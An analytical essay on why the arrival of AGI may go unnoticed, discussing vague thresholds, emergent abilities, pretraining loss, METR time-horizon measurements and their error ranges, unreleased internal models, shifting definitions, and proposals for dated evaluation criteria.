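The threshold for AGI is in one respect harder to locate than the point where grains of sand become a heap, because AI systems vary in many ways at once. If one model remembers better and another reasons better, there may be no fact about which is closer to being an AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that general intelligence has to be scored on many dimensions, but they still see a real gap between narrow and general systems.

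People can also cross an exact boundary without noticing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement, to the event horizon of a black hole. Someone who crosses it can never return, but to them "everything still seems the same as before".

### Why progress can look sudden

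Most useful work takes several steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Practically 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% looks like a minor improvement, but it raises the success rate on hundred-step tasks from almost zero to more than a third. Someone who measured only single steps could overlook the change, while someone who measured only whole tasks would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Real systems can sometimes correct their own mistakes, so their progress is usually less abrupt.

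Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that it couldn't have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 did very badly at sums with two- and three-digit numbers until their scores jumped at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

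Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain, a test of five-digit arithmetic with no partial credit shows no progress until a model can get every digit right. If the test includes easier sums and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise gradually as models get larger.

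This explains the jumps well, but they still matter. All-or-nothing scoring often suits real work. A bank transfer fails, for example, if one digit of the account number is wrong. A system that improves smoothly could therefore still cross a practical threshold in a single release. It is also much easier to find a smooth measure afterwards than to use it beforehand to predict when a model will become useful.

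### What a smooth measure misses

Pretraining loss is the smoothest measure of progress in common use. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen:

loss = the mean of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of language models on a sample of the company's own code. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave to the right token was 37%, 40% and 47%. That probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5, a fluent chatbot, and the model that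 began to solve open problems.

Later training also contributed to the difference, but nobody could have predicted the new abilities from the loss. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He says OpenAI may not be testing for them, so an important ability could appear without anyone looking for it.

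The loss has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

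Whether this will continue depends partly on its cause. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent automation by AI. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, OpenAI was partly catching up, and the fast rate may not last.

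The acceleration might also be partly an artifact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible source is a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its chart would understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the acceleration.

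A bigger problem for judging AGI is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect one of the largest advances in the field. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, more than doubled GPT-4's total score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining, especially in step-by-step reasoning, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage.

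Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Whether a change looks sudden, gradual or absent therefore depends a lot on which measure someone uses.

### Half the time or four times in five

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and an AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% or 80% chance of success.

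The table gives METR's estimates as of February 2026. The newest model's figures come from a larger set of tasks than the other models' figures.

| Model | Released | 50% success | 80% success | How many times longer at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

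At 50%, Opus 4.6 could do almost two days' work. At 80%, it could do about an hour's. METR's curve has the form

t(p) = t(50%) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ,

where t(p) is the task length at reliability p. For Opus 4.6, the two published figures make k about 1.9. Setting p to 99% then gives about nine seconds. This is an extrapolation and not a measurement, and METR declines to publish 99% figures because they would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort them. But it shows how far a headline about two-day tasks is from the reliability people expect of, say, a payroll clerk.

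The choice of reliability level also changes the date of any milestone. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. The 14-fold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is nearly four doublings, so if both grew at that pace, models would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 15 months after reaching it at 50%. Two judges who agreed on every measurement but chose different reliability levels could therefore date human-level performance more than a year apart.

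A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its odds vary from task to task. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore comes from its jagged profile. A user who knew which tasks the model always failed could avoid them, but someone judging whether it is an AGI has to count them.

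The estimates are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR corrected a mistake in March, and that by April its 50% figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its abilities. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

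The time-horizon scale is also uneven, so a rapid rise on the chart can reflect a small rise in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

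METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI and submitted them for grading to METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

AI agents appear to do worse on real work than the benchmark suggests. The curve for Opus 4.6 implies about 70% success on three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers and that the gap between them and real work is growing. OpenAI's figures roughly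 doubled between March and October, so performance on real work is also improving quickly, though from a lower level. Someone judging whether AGI has arrived might announce it too early by relying on the benchmark alone, or years late by waiting for flawless office work.

### Models that outsiders cannot try

A company can use a model for months before anyone outside tests it, as OpenAI did with some of its mathematical models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the recent acceleration in AI shows up only when unreleased models are counted.

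METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

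Measurements of public models also have gaps. METR takes at least one or two weeks to measure each model, and it skips some releases. At one point in 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time-horizon measurement.

A company's own staff could fail to notice an AGI, even when it isn't kept secret from them. Sloan, who once worked at Twitter, doubts that heavy users inside a company understand a product best. Twitter's employees used it constantly, yet in Sloan's view their understanding was deep but narrow, and they repeatedly failed to make the product clear to newcomers. AI researchers mostly ask their models for help with AI research, so they could have a system that matches people at nursing paperwork, tax advice and wedding planning, and find out only when nurses, accountants and couples started using it.

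### Raising the bar and lowering it

The computer scientist Larry Tesler observed that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has similarly complained that once a machine does something that seemed uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mechanical skill. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which seemed to be a good proxy for thinking but became much less important to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news.

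Some of these revisions were reasonable. Before Deep Blue, it was natural to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess that well. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so chess became weaker evidence of intelligence, even though the standard for intelligence had not changed.

A good way to tell whether someone has learned that the old test was inadequate or is moving the goalposts is to apply the new test to people. Replacing chess with learning an unfamiliar job doesn't raise the bar above human level, because most adults can do it, but replacing chess with winning a Nobel Prize does.

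Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives a reason for discounting high scores that passes this check. Developers were paying to train models in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to practise every program they might use. Patel argues that most of this training would be pointless if models could learn on the job. Models' success on unfamiliar games has since weakened the argument a little, but those games tested learning over minutes, and a job takes months to learn.

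Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute the doubts partly to reasonable worries about tests, but also to loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and fear of the economic consequences. The last three may explain why some critics object, but those critics can still be right, for example, that a model retains nothing from one day to the next.

Critics make the opposite charge against companies, that they can claim to have reached AGI by choosing an easy definition, or none, as in September 2026. Sloan suggests that companies also gain by not declaring it. A goal that is always just ahead can justify a bit more money and electricity, whereas a company that has reached its goal has to explain what changed. A theory of motives that can explain both a declaration and a refusal is hard to refute, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone wrote down the criterion beforehand.

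The arrival of AGI will be easier to miss if companies keep announcing it too early and skeptics keep dismissing each new result. People will have heard the same argument many times before the first true claim, so they will have little reason to pay more attention to that one.

### Proposed arrival dates

| Date | System | Who proposed it | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Sloan | One model handles a very wide range of language tasks without special training for each |
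| 2023 | ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at almost any information task that people can do, put into words and score |
| Early 2026 | Coding agents such as those built on Claude Opus 4.6 | Some programmers who used them | A "minimum viable" AGI, general enough for the name to be reasonable but not for everyone to agree |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Brockman | None given |
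| Not yet | None | Marcus | Success at most of the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage |

To support the first date, Sloan imagines showing the models of 2026 to the researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper, and is sure they would have called those models AGI. They might have, at least until they noticed what the models forgot. But this supports a date of 2026 rather than 2020. The researchers already had GPT-3 in 2020 and didn't call it AGI. In their paper, they said only that it was sometimes competitive with models trained for a particular task, which is a weaker claim than the one in Sloan's summary.

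Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could be programmed for general purposes. The analogy works well for generality but less well for AGI in the usual sense, which also requires human-level performance, and they admit that these models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. Their criterion also leaves out work whose quality is hard to score, such as managing a team.

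Sloan and Marcus could agree about everything GPT-3 did and still differ by more than six years on the date of AGI. Much of the apparent failure to notice AGI is disagreement about what to look for.

### Hindsight and forecasts

Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, he said, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. If something doubles every year, next year always brings as much growth as all previous years combined, so any year can feel like a turning point and the feeling is not evidence of one.

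The argument is sound, but it applies less to AGI than to the singularity. Ordinary human ability stays roughly constant while AI ability rises, so AI can reach the human level at a particular time. People may be able to measure when this happens, even though nobody can feel it.

Even superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is another reason to expect a late reaction.

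Specialists in measuring AI have also underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits forecasts for 2026 that she published on January 14, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. A month later, with ten months of the year left, she already felt that her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative".

Most such forecasts are about particular skills or test scores, so their failure doesn't show that AGI has arrived or soon will. One unexpected acceleration can also make every cautious forecast wrong at once, so the errors aren't independent. But people who expect AGI in the 2030s have little reason to prepare tests for it in 2026, and those tests take time to build.

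### What would help

Fixing and dating the criteria in advance also helps when the threshold is vague. A judge who can't justify one exact cutoff can publish several and record when a system passes each. Recording that a system passed the loosest test in March and has not yet passed the strictest would tell readers more than a single date, and nobody could quietly revise the record later.

Evaluators also need to repeat their tests and report error ranges. Suppose that one criterion is a 50% time horizon of eight hours, a working day. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Eight hours lies inside both ranges, so these results don't establish that AI crossed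 the line between the two models, although the headline figures suggest it did. Evaluators can date the crossing only to an interval, from the last model whose whole range is below the line to the first whose whole range is above it. Adding more tasks of around eight hours to the tests would shorten that interval.

Researchers can recognise in hindsight that a model crossed the threshold only if they can still test it. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). If companies kept retired models available, researchers could use a better test designed in 2030 to find out what the models of 2026 were able to do.

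Outside testers should get access to a model when a company starts relying on it internally, rather than at release. The Anthropic assessment shows that this is possible. Under its rules, Anthropic could redact confidential evidence, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered to the conclusions. Companies can also run each other's tests. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, so anyone can compare the two companies' models directly.
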